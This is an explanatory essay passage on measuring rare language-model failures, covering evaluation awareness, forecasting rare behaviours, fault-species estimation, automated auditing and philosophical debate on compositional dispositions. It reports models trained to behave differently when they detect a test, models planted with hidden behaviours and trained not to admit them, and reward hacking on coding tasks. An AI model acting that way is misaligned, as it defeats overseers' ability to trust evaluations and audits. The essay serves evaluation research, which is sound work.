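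Rewording the system prompts without changing their meaning changed the result. The model produced a valid label in only 960 of 2,880 trials, and 959 of those labels were "refuse". It refused in 32 per cent of trials with reworded evaluation prompts and 35 per cent of trials with reworded deployment prompts. So the model had learned to respond to particular wording, and there is no sign that it recognised a test from the meaning of the prompt.

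The natural way to measure evaluation awareness is to send the same prompts with and without a sign of testing and compare the replies. A tester who used only the reworded versions would have found almost no difference, although the original wording changed the model's behaviour completely. This comparison can show that a model responds to a particular cue, but finding no difference does not rule out a response to another cue.

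Santos-Grueiro presents the fine-tuned model as an answer to the objection that training favours simpler behaviour and so would not produce a switch like this. But he trained the model on examples that required the switch, so the experiment shows that a small model can easily learn one, not how often one would arise without such examples. He cites earlier studies in which models changed their behaviour when they were being assessed. His own two experiments are demonstrations on systems he built for the purpose, so they don't show how common evaluation awareness is in commercial models. He does not claim that good behaviour in a test implies deception.

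A model can respond to the difference between testing and deployment only as far as its input reveals that difference. Santos-Grueiro shows that the total variation distance between a model's behaviour in the two settings is at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the input and the setting (calculated with natural logarithms). Mutual information measures how much the input reveals about the setting.

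Suppose that half of all prompts come from tests, and that the best possible guess from the signal is right 55 per cent of the time in either setting. Then I is about 0.005, and the failure rate in deployment can exceed the rate in testing by at most about 10 percentage points. If the best guess is right 90 per cent of the time, the limit rises to about 86 points, which rules out very little. Making test prompts harder to distinguish from real ones therefore makes the results more informative, but it is hard to know how distinguishable they are. A tester can train a classifier to separate the two kinds, but even if it fails, the model may detect a difference that the classifier missed.

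### Sampling real conversations

The shop could draw its test prompts at random from the messages customers send. If 30 per cent of those messages are in Dutch, then about 30 per cent of the sample will be too, and even a sample of ten would miss Dutch entirely less than 3 per cent of the time. This works even if nobody thinks to test Dutch. The rule of three then gives a bound that applies to real use, and the prompts look real because customers wrote them.

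The logged messages are from the past, though, and customers may ask different things next year. If the total variation distance between last year's messages and next year's is 0.02, the failure rate can change by up to 2 percentage points. That may not matter much if the measured rate is 3 per cent, but it makes a measured rate of one in a million almost worthless as a guarantee, because next year's rate could be about 2 per cent.

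When a tester replays old conversations through a new model, the customer's second message is still a response to what the old model said. The tester can score the new model's reply at each point in the recorded conversation, but the conversations the new model would have had may go differently. A replay can also contain signs that it is a test, such as an old date or an order number that the live system no longer recognises. If the developer trained the new model on the same logs, the prompts are also not new to it.

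The shop can avoid most of these problems by releasing the model and checking a random sample of its live conversations. The prompts then come from the deployment distribution by definition, and the replies are the ones customers received. As long as the checking leaves no trace in the prompt, the model's replies can't depend on whether a conversation will be checked. But the shop learns about a failure only after it has reached a customer, and the estimate covers only the period sampled.

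Sampling live prompts also can't stop people who are trying to get something out of the model from changing their prompts later. Someone looking for the staff discount code will try one prompt after another and may share whatever works. A prompt that was absent from last month's sample could be common this month because it works.

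## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in the sample

If the furniture shop samples 1,000 conversations and finds no undeserved refunds, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.3 per cent. That still allows up to 300 undeserved refunds in the next 100,000 conversations. More samples would lower the bound, but counting also discards some of the evidence the shop already has. One message may have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting an undeserved refund and another a 1 in 10¹² chance, but if neither got one, the shop counts them the same way.

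### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues use that difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They define a prompt's elicitation probability, the q(x) of earlier sections, as the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour. Their method needs a random sample of prompts from the deployment distribution and the elicitation probability of each. If the behaviour is producing one particular sentence, a tester who can see token probabilities can calculate a prompt's elicitation probability in a single pass through the model. Otherwise the tester has to estimate it by drawing many replies to the prompt and counting how many show the behaviour.

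Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth largest value is a rough estimate of Q(100), and the largest is a rough estimate of Q(1,000). A shop that expects 100,000 conversations needs Q(100,000), which lies beyond its sample. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the largest values in big samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel pattern, fits the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. The score then rises in a straight line with ln n:

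−ln(−ln Q(n)) = a + b · ln n.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to the larger n. On this line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose the shop measures 1,000 prompts. The tenth riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the riskiest 1 in 10,000. If we use only these two points for simplicity, −log₁₀ Q(n) falls from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds.

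| Prompts n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Among 100,000 prompts, the riskiest should therefore produce an undeserved refund about once in 60 attempts. The same line also gives the aggregate risk, which is Jones and colleagues' term for the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets a single reply. This risk is about 1 in 8 for the 100,000 conversations but only about 1 in 750 for the test, so an ordinary pass-or-fail test would almost certainly have found no failures.

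Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 prompts. From samples of 100 to 1,000 of these, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. With samples of 1,000 prompts, the Gumbel method's average error fell to about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

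Jones and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, and the simpler method's 72 per cent. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 1,000 prompts to as many as 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

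Most of these tests counted only one exact sentence, so they missed replies that gave the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a key term anywhere in the reply. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would produce the term in more than half of its replies. This approach requires a lot of sampling, and it fails if the behaviour is so rare that no prompt produces it in 500 replies, because there are then no scores to fit a line to.

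The forecast can also fail if the rarest prompts differ in kind from the tested ones. If the sample contains no Dutch messages, its ten highest scores provide no information about how the model handles Dutch. Extending the line assumes that the riskiest prompts in deployment continue a trend already visible in the test. Jones and colleagues checked this assumption over at most three orders of magnitude and only for prompts from an unchanged distribution. They did not test it against people who adapt their prompts to the model's replies.

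### Reaching severe behaviour in stages

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) introduce RARETRAP, a method that needs a severity score for each reply but no token probabilities from the model under test. They studied replies that run to at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly, both of which cost the operator money without helping anyone.

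The method first defines a distribution over prompts. A computer draws a list z of 200 random numbers from the standard bell curve, and a fixed formula turns the list into 40 points, one for each position in the prompt:

e(i) = μ + C^½ Q R(i) z.

The points lie in the embedding space of a second language model, the surrogate. The vector μ is the average of the surrogate's token embeddings, and C describes how they spread around that average. The matrix Q (unrelated to Q(n) above) places the 200 numbers in the larger space, and R(i) rotates them differently for each position. The computer then replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the tokens into a text. Every possible prompt therefore has a definite probability, which is the chance of drawing a list of numbers that leads to it.

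The second part, subset simulation, reaches the severe replies in stages. The tester sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. From each of these, the computer takes nine further steps, making small random changes to the 200 numbers and rejecting any change that leads to a reply below the cut-off. The result is another 1,000 prompts, all representing the top tenth of the original distribution. The tester keeps the best 100 of these and repeats the process until at least a tenth of the current set reaches the target. If that happens after s rounds of selection, and k of the last 1,000 prompts reach the target, the estimate is

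p = 0.1ˢ × k/1,000.

For one Nvidia model, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the first cut-off was 637 tokens and the second 1,267. The published estimate of 0.93 per cent implies that 930 of the next 1,000 prompts reached 20,000 tokens, since 0.1² × 0.93 = 0.0093. The procedure took 1,000 + 900 + 900 = 2,800 queries. Random sampling with as many queries would have found about 26 replies that long, enough for a decent estimate, so staging helped little here. It helps more when the behaviour is rarer. Eshra and colleagues used 3,700 queries to estimate the rate of extreme repetition in Qwen3-14B at 0.041 per cent, and random sampling with as many queries would have found one or two cases.

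The experiments covered ten open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) in 40 combinations of model, surrogate and behaviour, and the method reached the target behaviour in all 40. In 16 of them, 200 queries were enough. The method stops that early only if at least 20 of the first 200 random prompts reach the target, so the behaviours in these 16 combinations were not rare under the chosen distribution, and the staging played no part. For example, Phi-4-reasoning reached 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts.

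Eshra and colleagues also tested two commercial models for overlong replies. GPT-5.4 used up its 20,000-token allowance on an estimated 1.3 per cent of prompts, nearly always because it spent all the tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the estimate was 0.034 per cent. The runs took 1,900 and 3,700 queries respectively.

They compared the method with ordinary random sampling in four configurations, and each time the average of five runs fell within the 95 per cent interval from sampling. They make no claim about accuracy for probabilities far below that range. The staging also needs a score that rises as replies get closer to the failure. Reply length is such a score, but the staff discount code either appears in a reply or doesn't. If every harmless reply scores zero, the tester has no basis for choosing the best 100.

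### What a probability under artificial prompts means

The prompts in these experiments are strings of about 40 tokens chosen by a formula, and few customers would type anything like them. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The choice of surrogate can also change the result a great deal, as in these estimates of the share of prompts with replies of at least 20,000 tokens.

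| Model under test | Surrogate: the model itself | Surrogate: Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Both columns are correct, since each gives a rate over a different set of prompts. The result also depends on the formula, even with the same surrogate. When Eshra and colleagues replaced their projection with a plain random one, the 75th percentile of reply length for one DeepSeek model fell from the limit of about 20,000 tokens to 1,222.

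They call the probabilities controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. The shop couldn't use importance weighting to convert them into deployment rates, because almost every message a customer would send has practically no chance of coming out of the formula. The actual rate could be far lower or higher than these probabilities.

The figures are still useful for comparing models on one fixed distribution, or for checking whether a change to a model has made overlong replies less common. Every overlong reply also came from an actual prompt, which someone could send again to run up the shop's bill.

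### Kinds of fault that nobody has seen

Both methods start with a behaviour the tester has already named. The shop may also wonder how many kinds of fault it has never seen, which statisticians call the unseen species problem. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used counts of rarely seen species to study the unseen part of an animal population, and how Efron and Thisted applied the idea to the words missing from Shakespeare's known writings.

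Under the Good–Turing estimate, published in 1953, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is about f₁/n, where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If any given observation had come last, it would have been of a new kind only if no other observation in the sample was of the same kind. This is true of f₁ of the n observations, so f₁/n is the share that would have been new.

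Suppose the shop reads 2,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds 200 faulty replies, which it sorts into 31 kinds. Twelve kinds occur once and five occur twice. The chance that the next faulty reply is of a new kind is then about 12/200, or 6 per cent. The chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of fault is about 12/2,000, or 0.6 per cent.

These figures are rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is about 0.61/n in the worst case, where n is the number of faulty replies. With 200 faulty replies, the typical error could be about 5.5 percentage points, almost as large as the estimate itself.

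The shop can also estimate how many kinds of fault there are in total. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use a formula that adds f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)) to the number of kinds already seen, where f₂ is the number seen twice. For the shop this gives 31 + (12 × 11)/(2 × 6) = 42, though the formula tends to underestimate. Spangher and colleagues were estimating how many useful prompt fragments their search had not yet found, and they point out that the result covers only what their own sampling process could still find. The shop's estimate likewise covers only faults that conversations like the sampled ones might reveal, so it would leave out any that only Dutch customers run into.

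The estimate also depends on how the shop sorts faults into kinds. If it counts a wrong price for each product as a separate kind, most kinds will occur once and the estimated chance of a new kind will be high, but grouping all wrong prices together lowers that chance. The estimate does not measure how serious a new fault would be.

Predicting how many new kinds a much larger sample would reveal is harder. If the new sample is t times the size of the first, the Good–Toulmin formula predicts

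t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

new kinds. If three kinds of fault occur three times in the shop's sample, the first three terms for t = 1 are 12 − 5 + 3. For t = 10 they are 120 − 500 + 3,000, and a small accident in the counts changes the total enormously. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) says that the formula performs well up to t = 1 but can become unstable beyond it.

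Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed version, which shrinks the later terms, to estimate how much language models know. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, discarded answers they could not verify and merged different names for the same theorem. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. ChatGPT-3.5 had named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189).

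Some of Li and colleagues' other results show the limits of such extrapolation. For one Mistral model, they estimated a total of 1,276 human diseases but 1,723 diseases affecting particular parts of the body, even though every disease in the second group also belongs to the first. For DeepSeek-V3, the estimated number of theorems exceeded the estimated number of all mathematical concepts, which include theorems. At least one figure in each pair must be badly wrong. They also used a single fixed prompt for each subject, so each total estimates only what that prompt might bring out, and another prompt might bring out more.

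The method is more dependable when it extrapolates only slightly beyond the sample, and it can help a tester decide when to stop repeating a prompt. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies Good–Turing to the different meanings among a model's replies to one prompt. If ten replies express three meanings, and only one of those meanings occurs just once, the eleventh reply has about a 1 in 10 chance of expressing a new meaning.

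### Automated auditors

A tester can also search for faults deliberately instead of relying on a random sample. An automated auditor is a language model that writes prompts for the model under test and uses the replies to choose what to try next. In Petri, a widely used auditing tool, the auditor invents the scenario, including the user's messages and the results of any software the tested model tries to use. A separate model then scores the transcript.

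One real address refutes the privacy officer's claim, even if the auditor obtained it through a contrived conversation. But the auditor can't tell from this one example how often customers would cause the same leak.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the fault, and let s be the probability that the search would find it if it were there. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a clean search is

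p(1 − s)/(1 − ps).

If the probability that a model has a certain kind of fault is 10 per cent before testing, a search that would find 95 per cent of such faults but finds none lowers it to about 0.6 per cent, while one that would find only 20 per cent lowers it to 8.2 per cent. A tester who doesn't know the search's detection rate therefore can't say how far a clean result lowers the probability.

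In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this detection rate by planting behaviours in models and having an auditor look for them. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned from example conversations and others from invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every copy, in one of two ways, not to admit to the behaviour, which made 56 models in total. The auditor, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

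With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

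The rates for single behaviours varied even more. Using chat alone, the auditor found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Among models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, it found scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, because that behaviour appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. With the best tools, the auditor found it in 15 of 16. When given summaries of Petri transcripts, the auditor found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Auditors with the summaries investigated less on their own and often pursued unproductive ideas from Petri.

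Because of this variation, repeating an audit helps less than one would expect from the average success rate. If every run had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of success, 16 runs would miss a behaviour only about once in a thousand times. If a single run finds a behaviour only 1 time in 16, 16 runs would miss it 36 per cent of the time. The scoring was also generous compared with a real audit, where nobody can tell the auditor which of its ten guesses is correct.

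A rate measured on planted behaviours may not apply to faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant behaviours may leave traces that make their models easier to audit. They also checked that each behaviour appeared in scenarios designed to bring it out. An auditor that finds a tendency to flatter everyone may have almost no chance of finding a fault that occurs in one conversation in a million, but a more capable auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might be better at finding both.

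The detection rate also depends on how the tester sets up the search. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri auditors different background material and kept the tested models the same. One of the behaviours was reward hacking, defined here as using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. When the auditors could consult a real software project for inspiration, the average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale for one pairing of auditor and tested model, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. When they could read transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark, the score rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this rise also appeared when the auditors got only the abstract of the benchmark's paper.

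Each combination had about 20 runs, and Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied. The rise from the transcripts also disappeared when they described the reward-hacking scenario differently. But a tester who had used only one of these set-ups could have reached a very different view of the same model. In another run, the auditor wrote its commands as plain text, so the audit never took place. That run still received the lowest possible score, the same score as a model that behaved well.

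## The hypothesis that complex dispositions are built from simple ones

The compositional hypothesis is that a language model's responses to complex prompts follow from simpler dispositions and a way of combining them. Similarly, a person who can add single digits and carry can use pencil and paper to work out sums that nobody has set before. If the hypothesis were true, a tester could check the simpler dispositions and how the model combines them, then infer its responses to complex prompts. Philosophers developed a version of the hypothesis for people, in reply to Kripke.

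### Too many sums

A person has no disposition to add numbers too long to take in, or to answer sums that would take longer than a lifetime, just as a model has none to answer sums that don't fit in its context window. Kripke uses this against the view that people mean addition by "+" because they are disposed to give the sum. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), he argues that the sceptic can redefine quus so that it matches addition for every pair of numbers the person is able to add, and gives 5 for all other pairs. All the answers the person is disposed to give then fit both functions.

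Philosophers call this the finitude problem. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, finds the name misleading because a person could have infinitely many dispositions involving "+" and still have none for sums with huge numbers. The problem is that the dispositions cover only a finite part of addition.

### Extended, factorizable and composite dispositions

Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, compares a person to a brittle glass. The glass could break in infinitely many places, including on a rock on Alpha Centauri, and it may not matter that the glass would decay before anyone could get it there. Similarly, a person's dispositions may determine the answer to a sum they will never finish. It is the answer they would accept if they repeated the procedures they are disposed to use as many times as the sum requires, even if they are not disposed to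 repeat them that often. Blackburn calls these dispositions "extended".

Neil Tennant (1997), building on a suggestion by Jon Cogburn, thinks Kripke asks too much of the person. *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism* (Podlaskowski 2012) quotes a passage in which Tennant proposes showing the person part of a long calculation and asking whether it is correct. For example, 67 might stand above 15, with 82 on the line below. The person can see that 7 and 5 make 12, so the 2 is right and a 1 carries over. They can also see that 6, 1 and the carried 1 make 8. They can do this without knowing how many columns lie on either side. Tennant calls the dispositions involved factorizable.

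Jared Warren (2020) distinguishes three kinds of disposition, which Guardo illustrates with addition. A person has a simple disposition to give an answer if they give it directly, as most people do for small numbers. They have a complex disposition to answer "3,997" to "1,091 + 2,906" if they get there by working through the columns. For longer sums they may have only a composite disposition, which means that they are disposed to do each of the linked steps and the steps together would produce the answer. Guardo imagines someone so slow that they would die on reaching the fourteenth column of 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825. That person is still disposed to add the 1 and the 3 in that column, so on Warren's definition they can have a composite disposition to give the right total.

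### A finite vocabulary

Linguists make a related argument. *Compositionality* (Nefdt and Potts, 2024) points out that people have limited vocabularies and memories but can produce and understand countless new sentences. Just 100 nouns, 100 verbs and 100 adverbs make a million sentences of the form "the kitten sleeps quietly", and nobody memorises them all. The usual explanation is that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Someone who understands "the kitten sleeps", and knows how "kitten" and "puppy" are related, also understands "the puppy sleeps".

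The linguists start from an ability that people clearly have and infer that some finite set of parts and rules must explain it. Their argument doesn't support the reverse inference that a tester would need, from success on finitely many simple prompts to a general ability that the model may lack.

Nefdt and Potts also distinguish three senses of "compositional". A system might carry out the steps of a compositional analysis. Its behaviour might merely allow such an analysis in principle. Or its inputs and outputs might look compositional although it has memorised some of them, as people may have memorised "better late than never". Outputs alone can show only that the tested cases look compositional. In December 2024 Nefdt and Potts wrote that large language models seem, at least in some instances, to carry out the steps, and that this may explain how they handle new expressions. This claim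 does not establish whether a particular model does so on a particular task.

The hypothesis also risks being trivially true. Nefdt and Potts report a formal result that any assignment of meanings can count as compositional if the meanings of the parts are allowed to be abstract enough. Even quus has a simple step-by-step procedure, which begins by comparing both numbers with 57. Anyone testing the hypothesis therefore has to specify the parts and how they combine.

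### Column addition as a test plan

Blackburn, Tennant and Warren were writing about what people mean by their words. Using their idea to plan tests of language models goes beyond their work, as does asking which of their critics' objections matter to a tester. Addition is a good place to start because its parts are clear.

Each column contains two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 from the column to its right, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. If a and b are the digits and c is the carry, then

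digit to write = (a + b + c) mod 10;

carry to the next column = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

"Mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10. The procedure also needs rules for starting, carrying and stopping. It starts at the right with a carry of 0 and moves left one column at a time, passing each carry to the next column and treating a missing digit as 0. After the last column, it writes down the carry if it isn't 0, and stops.

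There are 10⁴⁰ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros, but 200 short sums cover all the column cases. The tester can check 7 and 5 without a carry by asking for 7 + 5, and with a carry by asking for 79 + 51, where the 9 and the 1 produce the carry.

Suppose the model gets all 200 sums right and always gives the same reply to the same prompt. The tester can infer that it will also get the 10⁴⁰ longer sums right, but only by making three assumptions.

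| Assumption | Example of a model that violates it | A test that could reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses this procedure | It has memorised the sums of one- and two-digit numbers | Sums of three-digit numbers |
| It applies the procedure in the same way at every position | It mishandles every column after the twentieth | The same cases in later columns |
| It combines the steps correctly | It loses a carry that has to pass through several columns | 99,999,999 + 1 |

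If all three assumptions hold, the first column starts with the correct carry of 0, so it is one of the tested cases. The model writes the right digit and passes on the right carry. The second column then also starts with the correct carry, and the same reasoning applies to every later column in a sum of any length that fits in the context window. Without the assumptions, each model in the table could pass all 200 tests and still get many longer sums wrong.

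A tester can check part of the second assumption with 200 sums of 20 columns. In any column, exactly half of the 200 cases produce a carry, so the tester can choose the sums so that the next column receives a carry in 100 of them and no carry in the other 100. Repeating this for each column covers every case at every position, except in the first column, which never receives a carry. The sums would reveal a model that always mishandles 7 + 5 in the twelfth column. They provide no direct evidence about the twenty-first column, and they might miss a fault that depends on the digits in two columns at once.

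Column addition is also a finite-state machine with two states, one for a carry of 0 and one for a carry of 1. Chow's method could test a model's addition completely if the tester knew the largest number of states the model might have. A model that adds correctly for 20 columns and then fails needs extra states to count the columns. A column has 100 possible pairs of digits, so each extra state the tester allows for multiplies the number of test sequences by about 100. The tester can avoid these extra tests by assuming that the model treats every position alike, which rules out this kind of counting.

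The first assumption is particularly doubtful if the model gives its answer straight away. The procedure works from right to left, but a model writes its reply from left to right. The first digit of 4,999 + 5,000 is 9, while the first digit of 4,999 + 5,001 is 1, so the model has to take the last digits into account before it writes anything. It may do this by another method that works for short sums and fails for long ones.

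If the operator tells the model to write out each column first, the tester can check whether the written working follows the procedure. But the model produces each step in response to all the text so far, so it receives a different prompt when it adds 7 and 5 in the third column than when it adds them in the thirtieth, even though a person who knows the procedure would treat both as the same step.

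### Keeping the steps in order

Podlaskowski argues that dispositions to do the simple steps are not enough, because addition also requires doing them in a particular order. He calls this the combination problem. His example is someone with a wandering mind and almost no working memory who faces a sum of ten columns. They may be able to add the digits in any one column, but they can't keep track of where they are. With enough columns, everyone is in that position, so we can't assume that moving on from the trillionth column takes the same disposition as moving from the tenth to the eleventh.

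Martin Kusch made a related objection to Blackburn. Repeating a calculation need not lead to the right result, because a person might become less reliable with each repetition.

The combination problem affects testing as well as theories of meaning, because a model could get all 200 cases right and still combine them wrongly in a long sum. The problem is easier for a tester, since a theory of what "+" means has to cover every number, while a furniture shop needs correct totals only for baskets that customers might fill, and few of those totals have more than six digits. The tester can sample sums of the lengths that customers need. Any claim about much longer sums would still depend on the assumption that the model combines the steps as well there as it does in the tested sums.

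### Steps with unlimited inputs

Column addition has only 200 cases because there are only ten digits. Podlaskowski's input problem concerns words whose use doesn't break down into such small pieces. His example is the logical word "and". One rule lets us infer "p and q" from the sentences p and q, and another lets us infer p, or q, from "p and q". But p can be a sentence of any length. A person can't apply the rule to a sentence too long to take in, and there is no smaller step they could apply instead.

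For a theory of meaning, the difficulty arises with sentences too long for anyone to handle. For a tester, it arises even with ordinary inputs, because there can be too many to test. Suppose the shop's model handles a return by identifying the type of product, counting the days since delivery and deciding whether the customer's reason amounts to a fault. The shop can list its product types and the possible numbers of days, but it can't list every reason customers might write, so that step has no equivalent of the 200 cases. The tester can sample real messages to estimate how often the step fails, but that won't establish that it always works.

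Parts can also combine irregularly. Nefdt and Potts give the example of "pull strings", which means using one's influence, although neither "pull" nor "strings" has that meaning alone. A returns policy can contain similar exceptions. The rule for a clearance sofa that arrives damaged may not follow from the rules for clearance items and for damaged items. A tester who checks clearance and damage separately won't find out whether the model applies the exception.

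### Leaving out memory and attention

One reply to both of Podlaskowski's problems is to imagine an idealised person with unlimited memory, attention and time. That person could finish any sum, and their answers would show what the actual person means. But there are many ways to alter a mind so that it can hold larger numbers. Some of the resulting people might add, while others might compute a different function. Choosing one who adds assumes that the actual person meant addition, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Podlaskowski calls this the multiplicity problem.

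Podlaskowski proposes using an abstraction instead of an idealisation. A physicist might idealise a pendulum by giving its weight a size of zero, which is false, but abstract from its temperature by leaving the temperature out. Podlaskowski argues that abstraction avoids the multiplicity problem, because a quantity can have many false values but there is only one way to leave it out. He would leave memory capacity and attention span out of the description of the person, because he thinks they affect performance and not competence. The description would keep the dispositions for adding digits and moving between columns, without the limits that caused the combination and input problems.

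Another of Kripke's objections to idealisation was that we have no idea what someone with a vastly enlarged brain would do. Podlaskowski replies that this matters less for his abstraction, because the abstract person is defined as having the same simple dispositions as the actual one.

A tester who wants to predict the outputs of an existing model doesn't need to idealise it, so the multiplicity problem mostly doesn't arise. It would arise if the tester claimed that the model would add longer numbers correctly with a larger context window. There are many ways to build such a model, and the resulting models might not all give the same answers.

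Podlaskowski's abstraction doesn't help the tester. A physicist can ignore a pendulum's temperature because it barely affects the swing, but limits on memory and attention can change whether a person gets a sum right. Even if the abstraction explains what a person means by "+", it does so by leaving out factors the tester needs to predict the answer.

It may also be hard to separate competence from memory. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, consider a pocket calculator that can display and store only ten digits. If its processor adds one pair of digits at a time, the calculator probably needs its memory to combine those steps into the sum of two long numbers. Although it seems natural to say that the processor follows the rule for addition and that the display and memory merely limit its use, Handfield and Bird ask why the processor alone should determine which rule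 the calculator follows, and not the processor and memory together. They don't think the question is unanswerable, but they say that defenders of the dispositional view have yet to answer it.

Podlaskowski discusses a similar worry about neural networks, whose memory may depend on the same nodes and weights that do the calculating. He replies that a human brain has more structure than such a network, and cites research suggesting that mental arithmetic uses subsystems that scientists can separate from memory. Applying that reply to language models would require separate evidence about how they calculate. A theory of what a model means would need that evidence, but a tester doesn't need it to compare the model's totals with the correct ones.

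### Bricks and houses

Guardo objects to Warren that a composite disposition is not really a disposition. In his view, someone with a composite disposition to give the right total just has a collection of simpler dispositions that could produce it. He compares having a complex disposition to buying a house, and having a composite one to buying the bricks for a house. The same person might also have a complex disposition to give a wrong total, and Guardo thinks that, other things being equal, this should count for much more than the composite disposition to give the right one.

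For a tester, this objection is decisive if the model gets the whole sum wrong. Suppose the tester asks about each of the 15 columns in Guardo's example separately, supplying the right carry each time, and the model answers all of them correctly. It may still give the wrong total when asked for the whole sum in one prompt. The customer sees that total, so the 15 correct answers are at most evidence about how the model will handle the whole sum.

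Guardo also makes a broader objection, the Privilege Argument. People give different answers when they are alert than when they are drunk or tired, so a theory that bases meaning on dispositions must explain why only the alert dispositions determine what people mean. The explanation can't be that those dispositions produce correct answers, just as "suitable conditions" can't mean conditions in which the person adds correctly. This is a problem only for theories of meaning, since the shop has already decided which totals are correct.

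Warren tries to separate meaning from mistakes partly by requiring a stable answer, one for which the share of other answers approaches zero as the person keeps rechecking. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, replies with a function he calls temporal quaddition, which follows quus on every prime-numbered attempt and addition on the rest. For 68 + 57, it gives 5 on attempts 2, 3, 5, 7 and every later prime, and 125 on the others. There are 168 primes up to 1,000 and 78,498 up to a million, so the share of 5s falls from about 17 per cent to about 8 per cent. It approaches zero as the attempts continue, but the 5s never stop. Berg uses the example against Warren's theory, but it also matters for testing, because a falling error rate doesn't show that the errors will end.

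Other philosophers deny that a person must be disposed to produce every sum in order to mean addition. Båve (2020), in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, thinks it may be enough to accept the obvious inference that if there are m cats and n dogs, and no cat is a dog, then there are m + n animals that are cats or dogs. Someone could accept this and still be poor at arithmetic. If Båve is right, a tester could establish that a model has the concept of addition and still know very little about whether it will get a customer's total right.

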